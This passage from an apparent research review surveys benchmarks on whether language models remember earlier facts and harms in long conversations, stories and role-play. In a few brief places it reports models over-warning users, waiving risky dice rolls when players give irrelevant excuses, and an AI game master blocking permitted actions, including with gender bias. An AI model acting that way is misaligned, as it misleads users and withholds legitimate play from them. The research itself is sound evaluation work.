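| GPT-4.1 | 40,000 | 51 | 23 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 2,500 | 90 | 65 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 2,500 | 98 | 92 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40,000 | 93 | 78 | 40 |

Between 2,500 and 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning lost only 5 points on plain triggers, while GPT-4.1 lost 22. But GPT-5.2 lost 13 points in the second column, which is closer to role-play. "I've arrived" leaves an assistant with little to do except think of the cello, whereas the merchant's player always asks the model to narrate the shot.

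These losses can't be attributed to distance alone. To reach 40,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues inserted outside material before the trigger, which increased the total length along with the distance. For most everyday scenarios, this material came from a collection of short dialogues about travel and bookings, which also made the conversation far choppier. A conversation like the one about the cello went from about 17 turns to more than 1,200.

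The content of the filler seems to matter too. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the constraint and the trigger, and all its written reasoning stayed in the transcript. It gave the warning about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning and about 40% of the time after those that took 50,000. When the reasoning ran to between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47.1% after correct solutions (272 cases) and 37.8% after wrong ones (143 cases). The researchers think this suggests that a model that is having difficulty has less capacity to spare. But the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 10 points, so it is still uncertain whether failure affects the rate at a given length.

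### Requests, echoes and false alarms

Models are much better at acting on a fact if somebody has asked them to. The researchers rewrote the constraints to include a vague request, such as "if I seem to have forgotten about that, please give me a heads-up", without hinting at the later scene. In scenarios about objects and other changing circumstances, GPT-4.1's success on plain triggers rose from 57.4% to 100% at the base length and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. So the model could make the connection, but it often didn't treat a passing remark as something to come back to.

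This has a counterpart in fiction. A moneylender who swears to have his silver back the next time he meets the borrower tells the model what to do with the debt, while one who only counts out the coins leaves the model to infer it. A test that mixes the two kinds of scene would measure the effect of the wording as well as memory.

The wording of the later line matters as well. In one group of scenarios, the user breaks a personal rule, for example by asking for an 85-dollar sushi platter after resolving not to spend more than 50 dollars on a takeaway. The trigger in this group nearly always repeats words from the constraint, whereas in the three other everyday groups more than 94% of the pairs have no content word in common. GPT-4o still caught about 90% of the broken rules at 100,000 tokens, while its performance in the other groups collapsed. The repeated words probably help the model find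 the right place in the text, though checking an order against a spending limit may also be an easier connection to make. A player who types "the merchant draws the bow with his right hand" gives the model the same kind of help, which is one reason to fix the wording of the test scene in advance.

Systems that search a store of past messages depend on such pointers even more. In the scenarios about objects and circumstances, a standard search that picked six turns from a conversation of about 17 found the constraint in 72% of cases with a plain trigger, but only 24% when the user added an unrelated request. Picking six turns at random would have found it more than a third of the time. For example, a search based on "I draw my bow and ask the guard about the price of salt" might well return what the merchant said about salt and miss the turn that mentions the knife.

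Letting the model write its own reply to the constraint also seems to help it act on the constraint later. Normally the whole conversation, including the assistant's turns, was written in advance. When the researchers let the model write that one reply and changed nothing else, it was more likely to act later, at every length. In a distance test, a model may therefore be more likely to fail to act on a wound if the tester inserts it with a ready-made reply than if the model narrates it itself.

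A high rate of warnings can also be misleading. When the user had already solved the problem, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning still gave the warning 56% of the time. GPT-4o did so 17% of the time, largely because it rarely warned users at all. On a smaller sample, telling GPT-4o to be extremely vigilant raised its success on plain triggers from 60% to 88% but cut its success on resolved cases from 88% to 53%. An opposite instruction to GPT-5.2 reduced its false alarms somewhat but lowered its success on triggers with an extra request by 35 points. In a story, a similar false alarm would be the merchant's hand still trembling a year after a healer has mended it.

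The standard instructions also encourage this. They tell the model to watch for forgotten objects, approaching appointments, rules and unfinished tasks, and describe a reminder as "better than letting the user forget". The warnings in *TriggerBench* are therefore unprompted only in that the user doesn't ask for them at that moment. A role-play model without such instructions may well be less watchful, although it would also have fewer reasons to raise false alarms.

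### Rules that models recite and break

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, introduced StateTrack-Bench, which tests standing rules rather than passing remarks. The model receives a rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then gets related questions that don't repeat it, and is tested on whether it still follows the rule. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, for a total of 875 replies.

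To compare memory with behaviour, they fork the conversation: one copy continues with the next request, and the other asks the model to state the rule. For each of N cases, let b be 1 if the reply obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if the model states the rule correctly and 0 if it doesn't. There are then two kinds of mismatch:

- recalled but broken = (number of cases with r = 1 and b = 0) / N
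- obeyed but not recalled = (number of cases with r = 0 and b = 1) / N

Comparing recall and obedience case by case is important. Suppose that out of ten cases, a model recalls and obeys the rule in six, recalls but breaks it in two, and obeys without recalling it in two. Its recall and obedience rates are both 80%, so the difference between them is zero, even though the model does one without the other in four cases.

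The models failed 79 times, and in 70 of those cases (88.6%) they could still state the rule. Those 70 cases were 8% of all 875 replies. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but the pattern holds without it, as the other models could state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

The success rate barely declined with distance over this range. It averaged 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so most of the failures were already present near the start. Gemini was an exception, falling from 64% to 54%. Longer conversations gave mixed results. In 40 dialogues, GPT-5.4 fell from 92.5% at turn 20 to 82.5% at turn 50. In another check, on six models excluding Gemini, obedience was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three replies out of 72.

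Those last failures show why correct recall followed by wrong behaviour doesn't always mean that the model failed to apply a memory. Five of the seven at turn 50 involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply. A model may know that it has to report an exact number of words and simply miscount. A distance test therefore needs at least one version with the event very close to the test scene, to show that the model can write the consequence at all.

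A model can also follow a rule but fail to state it when asked. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in six cases out of ten, and in one published example it refused to say what the rule was. The question asked for all of its active instructions, which an assistant might mistake for an attempt to extract confidential ones. A question about the story, such as "Which hand is injured?", is unlikely to cause that problem.

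The published figures don't all fit together. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scores 98.4% overall but no higher than 96% on any of the five types of rule, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The main distinction between recalling and obeying is still useful, but the comparisons between types of rule aren't reliable enough to build on.

### Preferences that go unused

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measures the gap differently. Its benchmark, KnowAct, gives an assistant a history of about 30,000 tokens in which a user reveals 20 preferences or personal circumstances among many other topics. Each detail then has two tests in separate sessions. In the Know test, the user asks about the detail directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). In the Act test, the user makes a request to which the detail is relevant, such as asking for a place and a packing list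 for a spring picnic. The answer passes only if it takes the allergy into account in a way that the same model's answer without any history does not.

From these pairs the researchers calculate a utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = (passed both tests) / (passed the Know test)

If a model remembers 80 of 100 facts and acts on 40 of those, its utilisation rate is 50%. Even the best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, acted on only about two-thirds of what it remembered. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 16.3%, rising to 54.6% with Mem0, a system that extracts short factual statements from conversations and searches them later.

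Feng and colleagues examined all 722 instances in which the Mem0 version passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original passage containing the preference. If it then passed, they attributed the failure to the search (30.7% of cases). If it still failed, they gave it a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They attributed the failure to understanding the passage if that helped (53.0%), and to applying the fact if it didn't (16.2%).

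So a correct answer to a recall question doesn't prove that a memory system supplied the fact when it mattered. An allergy is easier to find when the user asks "Do I have any allergies?" than when the user says "Plan me a picnic." When users had stated the preference outright, failed searches accounted for almost half of the failures. A distance test on the bare model avoids this problem because the whole transcript is in the input for both the recall question and the later task. The large share of misunderstandings is still relevant to that test, because it suggests that a reminder that states the injury plainly may help more than one that repeats the original scene, at least for a small model of this kind.

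In the result closest to the merchant's misfortunes, systems were least likely to act on health and medical facts. Emotional difficulties came next, even though they were the easiest to recall. The researchers suggest that such facts take more specialised reasoning to apply. The scoring may also have contributed, since a model that recommends allergy tablets for everybody's spring picnic gets no credit for recommending them to the user with the allergy. The result is not evidence of a softening tendency, because the health facts had no pleasant counterparts that were as vivid and as easy to apply.

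### Characters with the right memories

MemReal-Bench, by Jia and colleagues, comes closest to role-play. It consists of long dialogues between users and fictional characters, generated from patterns in a month of real conversations. It has 310 scenes in which a memory should shape the character's reply and 511 direct questions about earlier facts. A character can pass a scene without mentioning the past, for example by keeping the distance that a user once asked for, as long as the reply contains something that the user's latest line could not have suggested by itself.

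Given exactly the memories it needed, the model answered 96.67% of the direct questions correctly but used the memories properly in only 50.65% of the scenes. The direct questions relate to just 176 of the scenes, those about past facts and the rules of the fictional world, and in these the model used the memories properly slightly more often, about 56% of the time. It did worst when the character had to adapt to the user's established preferences, succeeding in 7 of 35 scenes. With no memories, the model passed 8.71% of the scenes.

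Distance can't explain why half of the memories went unused, because the prompt was short. It contained a description of the character, the last ten turns and the relevant memories. If the same happened in a distance test, the lapse rate would already be high at the shortest distance, and a tester who had run only the longest version might blame the context window.

MindMem, the researchers' own memory system, scored 59.03%, higher than the model scored when given the right memories directly. Before the main model writes its reply, a smaller model reads the records of the character, the user and their relationship, selects what is relevant, and adds a short note on what the user may need. MindMem may have done better because it included why a memory mattered, but it also supplied material that the plain memories lacked.

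The system still failed in 127 scenes, and the researchers examined the model's input in 100 of them. In 36, the needed memory had never reached the model. In the other 64, the model received the memory but did not use it properly in its reply. They chose the 100 scenes to cover all five scene types and to focus on failures of use, so 64% is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in general. The sample does show that both faults occur in the same system, and that reading only the finished reply would not have been enough to distinguish them.

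These verdicts are less reliable than the ones about direct questions. The automatic judge agreed with a human majority on 80% of the scenes in a sample, compared with 93.3% of the direct questions, and the human judges often disagreed with each other. Some of the failures may also be good replies, because a friend who remembers an awkward evening may be right not to show it.

A similar gap appears in real conversations with more recent models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, used about 80,000 messages from 50 Chinese group chats that included an assistant. The best memory system scored higher than the full history on recall (0.621 against 0.570) but much lower on requests that depended on the past (0.247 against 0.431). The two tests have different scoring rules, so the drop from one to the other means little, but the reversal shows that a system can improve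 recall and still make the assistant worse at using past information. Even with the full history, the score for use fell from 0.505 when a request depended on a single fact to 0.303 when a later message had changed an earlier one. For example, if a trip had moved from May 1 to April 30, a good reminder had to give the new date.

### Is finding the fact still the problem?

The near-perfect recall in *TriggerBench* seems to conflict with Veseli and colleagues' finding that position affects reasoning mainly by making facts harder to find. If GPT-4o could find the constraint 98% of the time at any length, difficulty finding it should not explain why its warnings became much rarer as the conversation grew.

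The two results are compatible because the tests give the model different cues. The question about Samantha and Julian named what to look for, as a recall question about the cello does, but "I've arrived" does not. A model can be excellent at finding a fact named in a question but poor at finding it without that cue. GPT-4o's results with echoing triggers suggest this, since its performance held up at 100,000 tokens when the later line repeated words from the earlier one.

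On this reading, the failures in *TriggerBench* may be retrieval failures that a recall question cannot detect. Alternatively, the model may retrieve the fact but give it too little weight relative to its current task. The large losses from an added request fit either explanation, and no experiment here examined the models' internals to decide between them. The half-used memories in MemReal-Bench show that the second problem does occur, because the model had almost nothing to search through there.

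A correct answer about the merchant's wounded hand doesn't show that the wound's position in the transcript is harmless. If clean shots become more common as the wound moves farther back, while the recall answers stay perfect, distance is still affecting the story. Simply discarding the runs with wrong answers wouldn't help either, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways.

Models could also err in a different direction in fiction. In most of these tests, acting on the memory helps the user, for example by saving a cello, preventing an allergic reaction or keeping a secret off a shared screen. Training an assistant to be helpful therefore encourages it to speak up. In the bow scene, acting on the memory makes the player miss. A model that tends to please users might reliably remind passengers about the trunk but still let wounded archers hit the target.

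## Do models let harms lapse even when the harm is recent?

Models probably do let recent harms lapse to some extent, but nobody appears to have measured this directly. When models write whole stories, they tend to avoid downfalls, make their characters friendly and settle trouble early. When they referee a game, their mistakes nearly always spare the player a risk, even if the danger is in the same short prompt. But most of this evidence concerns endings, moods and characters, not particular injuries, and none of it compares a harm with an equally vivid piece of good luck. The newest study of role-play also found that models made characters cautious and cool, not cheerful.

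Short texts are useful for spotting a softening tendency, because they give a model little chance to lose anything.

### Happier stories than people write

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected the plots of 819 recent films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a synopsis for each, based on the genre and a disguised version of the title and opening. Trained annotators then sorted 440 of the synopses by how the hero's fortunes changed. In 14.6% of the human stories, fortune fell steadily, and in another 9.3% it fell, recovered and fell again. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.3% and 1.7%. Fortune rose steadily in 13.0% of GPT-4's stories and 4.4% of the human ones.

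That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the numbers are out of date. They are also weak evidence about whether consequences last. More than half of GPT-4's stories had an arc known as "Man in a Hole", in which the hero gets into trouble and finds a way out. A merchant who loses the use of his right hand, learns to shoot with his left and wins an archery contest follows that arc, and the wound affects every step of it. A tragedy can ignore the wound, for example if the merchant makes a perfect shot with his right hand and then drowns.

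*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) looked at relationships instead of endings. The researchers had four models from OpenAI and Google write about 250 science fiction stories each, and compared them with 168 human ones from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. A program cut each story into about a hundred passages and linked any two characters who appeared in the same passage. Each link scored +1 if the overall tone of the pair's shared passages was positive and −1 if it was negative.

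The average score was −0.061 for the human stories and between 0.235 and 0.659 for the four models. Each link is either +1 or −1, so an average of w means that (1 + w) / 2 of the links are positive. That is about 47% for the human stories and between 62% and 83% for the models.

The score reflects the tone of the passages, though, not how the characters feel about each other. Two friends under fire would get −1, and a moneylender who smiles as he names his terms might get +1. Part of the gap may also come from comparing old magazine-style fiction with output from 2024 models. Still, a model that writes pleasant characters around the merchant may well make the moneylender pleasant too.

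### Tension that fades early

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how soon a story gives away its ending. Starting a tenth of the way in, they stopped after each sentence and had a model write 100 guesses at the ending. A second model compared each guess with the real continuation, and the score at that point was the fraction of guesses that were wrong. Over the last fifth of the text, the score averaged 0.607 for stories from *The New Yorker* and 0.215 for stories by ten leading models.

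Within the ten measuring points after a local peak in uncertainty, the score fell to 52% of its peak in the *New Yorker* stories and to 23% in the models' stories. So the models answered a question almost as soon as they raised it.

A story can be predictable without being soft, so this result may not show the merchant's problem, though it sounds similar. For example, a moneylender who collects every debt on the day it falls due is both predictable and harsh. The guessing model may also be better at predicting text by other models than text by people. Amateur human writers scored only 0.311 and 0.375 near the end, much closer to the models than to the professionals, so a good part of the gap may be due to skill.

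Instructions can change some of this behaviour. When Sui and colleagues gave a model a detailed plan of what to withhold and when, the gap between its stories and those in *The New Yorker* narrowed by roughly half.

### Unpleasant characters

Softening could also work through the characters. The debt will lapse if the model can't convincingly play a man who wants his money back.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test called Moral RolePlay from 800 characters in novels. It has 200 characters at each of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. A model received a profile and a scene and played the character. A judge model then looked for departures from the profile and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

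S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ the highest single rating and T the number of turns in which the character spoke. For example, a villain who speaks four times and slips twice, with ratings of 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

On average, the models scored 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, the group that would include a moneylender who puts his own silver first. The total drop from paragons to villains is small, at 0.59, since a single extra slip of the mildest kind lowers the score by about 0.5.

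A model can also score low without making the villain nicer. In one scene, two schemers were supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. A moneylender played like that would remember the debt and shout for repayment. In the 2025 preprint of *Too Good to be Bad*, hypocrisy and deceit carried higher average penalties among villains (3.55 and 3.54) than cruelty (3.33). The penalty for loyalty was higher still, at 3.74, though only 23 of the villains had that trait. Models therefore seem to have at least as much trouble with complicated motives as with nasty ones. Yi and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to games.

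If models have a general weakness with unpleasant characters, it should be about as large in a long conversation as in a short one. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, come closest to testing this. They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters and classed each part of a profile, such as morality or worldview, as positive or negative. In single-question interviews, all five models scored 0.05 to 0.30 points lower on a five-point scale with characters whose morality was negative. Most personality traits, such as being outgoing or shy, made less difference. In conversations among three characters, scores fell as the number with negative morality rose.

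Jun and colleagues report that these patterns stay consistent across conversation lengths, as a general tendency would predict. This support is thin, because they graph the turn-by-turn results without testing whether the gap grows or shrinks, and they compare lengths only up to 24 turns. Morality is also part of the character's profile, which stays in the model's context throughout. The merchant's wound happened once, and a model may treat a past event differently from a standing description.

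### Caution without cheerfulness

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on role-play with recent models. The study stopped 40 stories and scripts between 50% and 70% of the way through, then had each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the main characters in every one from that point. A judge model rated each replay and the author's own continuation at five points on mood, upheaval, the warmth of relationships and how close the central conflict was to being settled.

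For all six models, the replays were darker and cooler on average than the originals. A simple bias toward happy endings would have had the opposite effect. The replays were also less eventful and left the central conflict less settled. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories. In one script, a secretary can save her cousin by accepting a deal. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

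This conflicts with the earlier results less than it seems to. The lower mood and warmth came mainly from 20 Chinese drama scripts whose originals end happily, so both had more room to fall. GPT-4 had also planned whole plots for its film synopses, while here each character chose only the next move and nobody steered the story towards an ending.

In the merchant's case, the study suggests another way a debt might fade. The moneylender mentions the silver and looks at the merchant for a while, but neither collects the debt nor forgives it. Whether this counts as a lapse depends on how weak an effect the scoring rule accepts.

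The researchers also looked at single decisions, removing the character's profile, keeping the name, location and memories, and recording what the model did by default. A judge placed every action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force, threats or theft. In 2,824 decisions by characters who had stayed in role, the default was weaker than the profile called for in about one in six cases and stronger in about one in ten, so the models lean slightly towards restraint.

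Zhang and colleagues argue that the model also limits how far a character will go when the profile is in place. The table below gives percentages for all six models together. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| The profile calls for | Share of decisions | Weaker action | Matching action | Stronger action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 0 | 67 | 33 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 3 | 69 | 28 |
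| Press | 52.9 | 3 | 86 | 11 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 8 | 85 | 7 |
| Cross a line | 17.5 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

When the profile called for crossing a line, characters did something milder a fifth of the time. This could reflect a limit on harm, but crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any mismatch there has to be a weaker action, even if the judge simply made an error. Across all decisions, characters went further than the profile called for in about 10% of cases and fell short in about 7%. A pull towards the middle of the scale would explain these results at least as well as a dislike of harm.

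The study can't show whether the six models would let a wounded hand spoil a shot, because they only chose the characters' actions. A separate model, the same in every replay, decided the outcomes. In an ordinary role-play, one model decides both.

### Referees who let players off

In *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop horror game, a player must roll dice to determine whether an action succeeds when it is risky and failure would matter. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models could tell when an action needed a roll. Each model was given a short description of the situation and the player's statement. Everything it needed was in one prompt, so the test did not measure the effect of distance.

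On average, the models waived 9.26% of the necessary rolls but demanded a roll for only 0.08% of the routine actions. This is the best evidence that models err in the player's favour, although the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The routine actions carried no risk, so they were easy to recognise. The answer form also had no option for an action bound to fail, so a model that thought a leap was hopeless would count as having waived the roll.

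The models' error rate depended heavily on the player's wording. They misjudged 3.63% of plainly worded actions, 9.58% when the player claimed to be an expert and 17.05% when the player gave a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. Compared with plain wording, such a reason raised the rate from 8% to 43% for GPT-5.4 and from 0.9% to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some models will therefore probably ignore a wound if the player types "I've shot with worse than this, so I steady my hand and hit him".

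Even with plain wording, how lenient the models were depended on the scenarios. They waived 0.34% of the necessary rolls in scenarios written by GPT-5.4 and 6.71% in those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single leniency rate for "language models" would therefore mean very little.

Models can also be too strict. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes an AI game master whose judge model blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. It also stopped a female character from exploring a dungeon alone, but let a male character do the same. In one of the interactive films tested by Ma and colleagues, the player started a ship's self-destruct sequence and the narrator halted it without explaining why. These single cases don't show how often models are too strict, but they count against the idea that models allow everything a player tries. Players' complaints that a game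 ignores damage are also anecdotes, and players are more likely to report a wound that vanished than one that lasted.

### Why a model might soften

If a model lets the merchant's wound lapse only five turns after the stabbing, one possible reason is its training. Developers usually train chat models on human ratings of their answers, and Tian and colleagues suggest that this makes the models' stories more positive. Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the weak villains. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team tested its idea directly, which would mean comparing the same model before and after the training in question.

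The two benchmarks on villains and dice rolls also give some reason to doubt that a single cause is at work. If a general agreeableness made models both poor villains and lenient referees, the same models should do badly at both. Three models appear in both studies:

- Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score of 18 models, but as a referee it made fewer errors than average (4.52% against 7.95%).
- DeepSeek-R1 came ninth as a villain and was the second-worst of 22 referees, with 16.48% errors.
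- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth as a villain and was the third-best referee, with 3.39%.

Three models can't settle the matter, but softness in playing a character and softness in judging an action may well be separate habits.

Genre is another possible cause. Adventure heroes often take a knife in one scene and climb a rope in the next, and a model that has learned from such stories may drop the wound because the stories usually do. "Man in a Hole" was the most common arc in the human film plots too. If genre is the cause, the wound should last longer in a grim survival story than in a swashbuckler, even with the same model and distance.

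The model may also be deferring to the player. In that case, the wound should lapse mostly when the player announces a hit, and much less often when the player only draws the bow. The dice-roll results make this a serious possibility, and the tester can check it by changing only one line.

Or the model may overestimate the merchant's chances. The tester can check this by asking, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely a man with a stabbed hand is to hit a guard at forty paces. If the model answers that he would almost certainly miss but narrates a perfect shot in the story, the narration contradicts the model's own estimate, so misjudging the injury doesn't explain the shot.

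### When players want it

Softening a harm is sometimes the right choice. Someone playing a comic adventure may not want the merchant to keep fumbling objects for the next 250 turns. A lasting injury takes options away from the player, who may never have agreed to a harsh game. It can also leave less room for the parts of the story the player came for.

Human game masters make allowances of this kind. Chen and colleagues left social skills such as persuasion and intimidation out of their benchmark because human referees judge them differently, depending on the other character's personality and the pace of the drama. Much of what the moneylender and the treacherous companion might do falls into this category. Two good game masters could reasonably disagree about how hard the moneylender should press for his silver.

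A player's wish for light play is a good defence for dropping an injury only if the model responds to what the player wants. A model that lets a wound fade in a comedy but keeps it in a war story is adapting to the kind of story the player wants. The defence fails if the model still drops the wound after the player has asked for injuries to matter.

Softening a harm can also take away a story the player wants. A player who has spent an hour planning revenge on the companion who sold the merchant to bandits will be disappointed if the companion returns as a cheerful friend and nobody mentions the bandits. A light story can still use the merchant's wound, for example by having him draw the bow with his bad hand, miss the guard and hit the innkeeper's hat.

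## What happens to earlier events in long stories and role-play?

Models contradict or drop earlier events in long stories, sometimes even when the prompt lists the facts they need. In conversations of more than 100 rounds, their characters drift back towards the model's ordinary manner. It is less clear how much of this depends on where an event sits in the text. Six recent studies use stories, plays or role-play, so their material is closer to that of a distance test than the material in studies of assistants is. But none both plants a harm at chosen distances and checks whether the model remembers it.

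### Contradictions in finished stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking model looks for passages that conflict, quotes both, and sorts the errors into 19 types in five groups: time and plot, characters, the fictional world, factual details, and narrative style. In one story, for example, a man with blue eyes has emerald eyes eleven paragraphs later.

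The best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, made 0.113 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520 per 10,000 words, and a few older open models made more than 3. The true rates are higher, because the checker caught only 55% of deliberately inserted errors in a trial.

Error counts grew roughly linearly with story length. If models retained less and less of the beginning as they wrote, the counts would probably grow faster than that.

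### The middle of a story is not the middle of a context

Li and colleagues report that the contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. This differs from the weak middle in the Wikipedia tests because a model writing a story has only the prompt and what it has written so far, so when it writes the middle of the story, it is working at the end of the available text.

Suppose a model writes the merchant's adventure in one go, at 9,000 words, with the stabbing at word 2,000 and the bow scene at word 4,500. A reader finds the clean shot halfway through the finished story. But when the model writes that scene, the text is only 4,500 words long, so the wound has a depth of 44% and a distance of 2,500 words. If the bow scene comes at word 9,000 instead, the wound has a depth of 22% and a distance of 7,000 words. The position of a mistake in the finished story is therefore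 not enough to determine the depth or distance of the fact it contradicts.

The clustering is also weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues give average positions for seven types of error. Contradictions about dates and times appear on average 48.9% of the way through the story and those about quantities 40.6%, but the other five averages are below 40%. An average near the middle also wouldn't prove that errors cluster there, since errors spread evenly over the story would average 50%.

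A better comparison accounts for where the original facts appear, which for most of the types is about 22% of the way through the text on average. If a contradiction were equally likely anywhere after its fact, contradictions would appear at (22 + 100) / 2 = 61% on average. The real averages are lower, so contradictions tend to come fairly soon after the fact, or the checker is better at spotting pairs that are close together.

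Geographical contradictions have the largest average gap between fact and contradiction, at 31.0% of the story, and slips in narrative perspective the smallest, at 4.7%. This difference may have little to do with memory, because the model determined when each fact came up again, and a distant city may come up less often than the narrator's point of view. Some of the geographical pairs also seem to be in the wrong order, with the "contradiction" before the "fact". The average positions of the two are only 18.8 points apart, and the average gap, which ignores direction, could not be as large as 31.0 if every fact came first.

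### Setups that never pay off

The error type in ConStory-Bench that most resembles a lapse is the abandoned plot element, such as a promised confrontation that never happens. It is not among the seven types with published positions. An abandoned element has no second position to record, so counting these omissions requires knowing where the element should have returned.

Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, divide a plot thread into a setup, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel (the setup). Much later, the investigation uncovers a hound and a villain who needs something with Sir Henry's scent (the trigger). The reader then learns that the villain took the boot to train the hound (the payoff). A writer can leave the boot unmentioned until the trigger without having forgotten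 it. Similarly, nobody on the merchant's voyage has to mention the debt until the moneylender walks in and makes it relevant.

The researchers extracted 629 such threads from summaries of 148 books. The median distance from setup to payoff was 13 sentences, and the longest was 230. They cut each summary just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. A judge model gave 1 point if the sentence delivered the book's payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With an ordinary prompt, the average scores of six models ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

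Yun and colleagues don't report how often the payoff was missing, but the average score sets limits. Let s be the average and p the share of sentences that delivered the payoff. If all the others were neutral, then s = p + 0.5(1 − p), so p = 2s − 1. If all the others were contradictions, then p = s. The true share is somewhere between:

2s − 1 ≤ p ≤ s

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of the six models, at 0.657, which means it missed the payoff in 34% to 69% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.569, so it missed the payoff in 43% to 86%. The setup was in the text every time, usually not far back.

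Many of these misses may not be lapses, though. The model had only one sentence to write and wasn't given the rest of the book. A sentence that explained the boot in another way, or kept up the suspense for another line, would probably count as neutral. With the researchers' own method, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.94, but that method puts the expected payoff into the prompt. This shows that the models can write a consequence when they are told it, which is much easier than working it out.

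In a second experiment, the models read each summary one sentence at a time and had to identify when the payoff arrived. Given a plain-language description of the open setups, GPT-4.1-mini was right to within three sentences in 58% of cases. Nearly all of its timing errors were early: it reported the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. The over-vigilant assistants in *TriggerBench* raised similar false alarms, so a model that is watching for consequences may report them too soon.

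Yun and colleagues also describe a gap between recognising a payoff and writing it, because GPT-4.1-mini's continuations scored only 0.453 in this experiment. Payoffs the model failed to recognise seem to count as zeros in that score, since it is below the recognition rate for every model. If so, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 0.453 / 0.58 = 0.78 on the payoffs it recognised, and the gap is much smaller than it looks.

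### Contradictions with the facts in view

Role-play adds a player who can interfere with the story. In NCP-Bench, the test by Ma and colleagues that keeps a ledger of facts, a second model plays a difficult character in one of 100 film plots. The plots start with an average of about 17 facts and 12 commitments, which are rules about the plot, such as that a betrayal has to come after the alliance it breaks. A run ends at the first confirmed conflict, at turn 100, or when the story has reached all the plot's required goals.

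Of 600 runs with six models, only 3.5% reached turn 100 without a conflict, and very few reached all the goals. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs still going after 20 turns. One of the researchers showed that a person can do the task by narrating *Iron Man* against the same kind of player, dealing with all 19 of the player's moves and completing the plot. All six models failed on that film, five of them within four turns.

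Ma and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- The narrator contradicts an established fact.
- The narrator reveals something too early, such as the name of a villain nobody has identified yet.
- The narrator rewrites the story to undo something the player has done.
- The narrator ignores the player's action.

Contradicted facts are the most common type, occurring in 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In a run based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, for instance, a raft was fully inflated after the river rapids. In a later village scene, the narrator described it as deflated, though nothing had happened to it in between.

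The share of surviving runs falls as the turns add up, which might look like an effect of distance. But since a run ends at its first conflict, this share would fall even if the risk stayed the same. With a constant risk p per turn, the share left after t turns is

(1 − p)ᵗ

For GPT-5.2, a 42% survival rate after 20 turns corresponds to a risk of about 4.2% per turn, which would give an average run of about 23 turns. The actual average was 33, so the runs that got past turn 20 lasted longer than a constant risk predicts, probably because the most difficult films had dropped out by then. These figures don't show that the risk rises as the story gets longer. Kimi-K2.5 lasted fewer than three turns on average. The narrator's replies were limited to 150 words, so its story was only a few hundred words long when it broke down.

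The narrator also had little need to search the old text, because its prompt included the current list of facts at every turn. The prompt also included an instruction not to let the player's wording "erase consequences", but the narrator still contradicted the facts. Part of the reason may be that the prompt made advancing the film's plot the highest priority, above carrying out the player's action, which could lead the narrator to undo whatever gets in the plot's way.

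The difficult player explains only part of the problem. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average, up from 22 with the difficult player, but it still contradicted a fact in 56% of runs, down from 60%.

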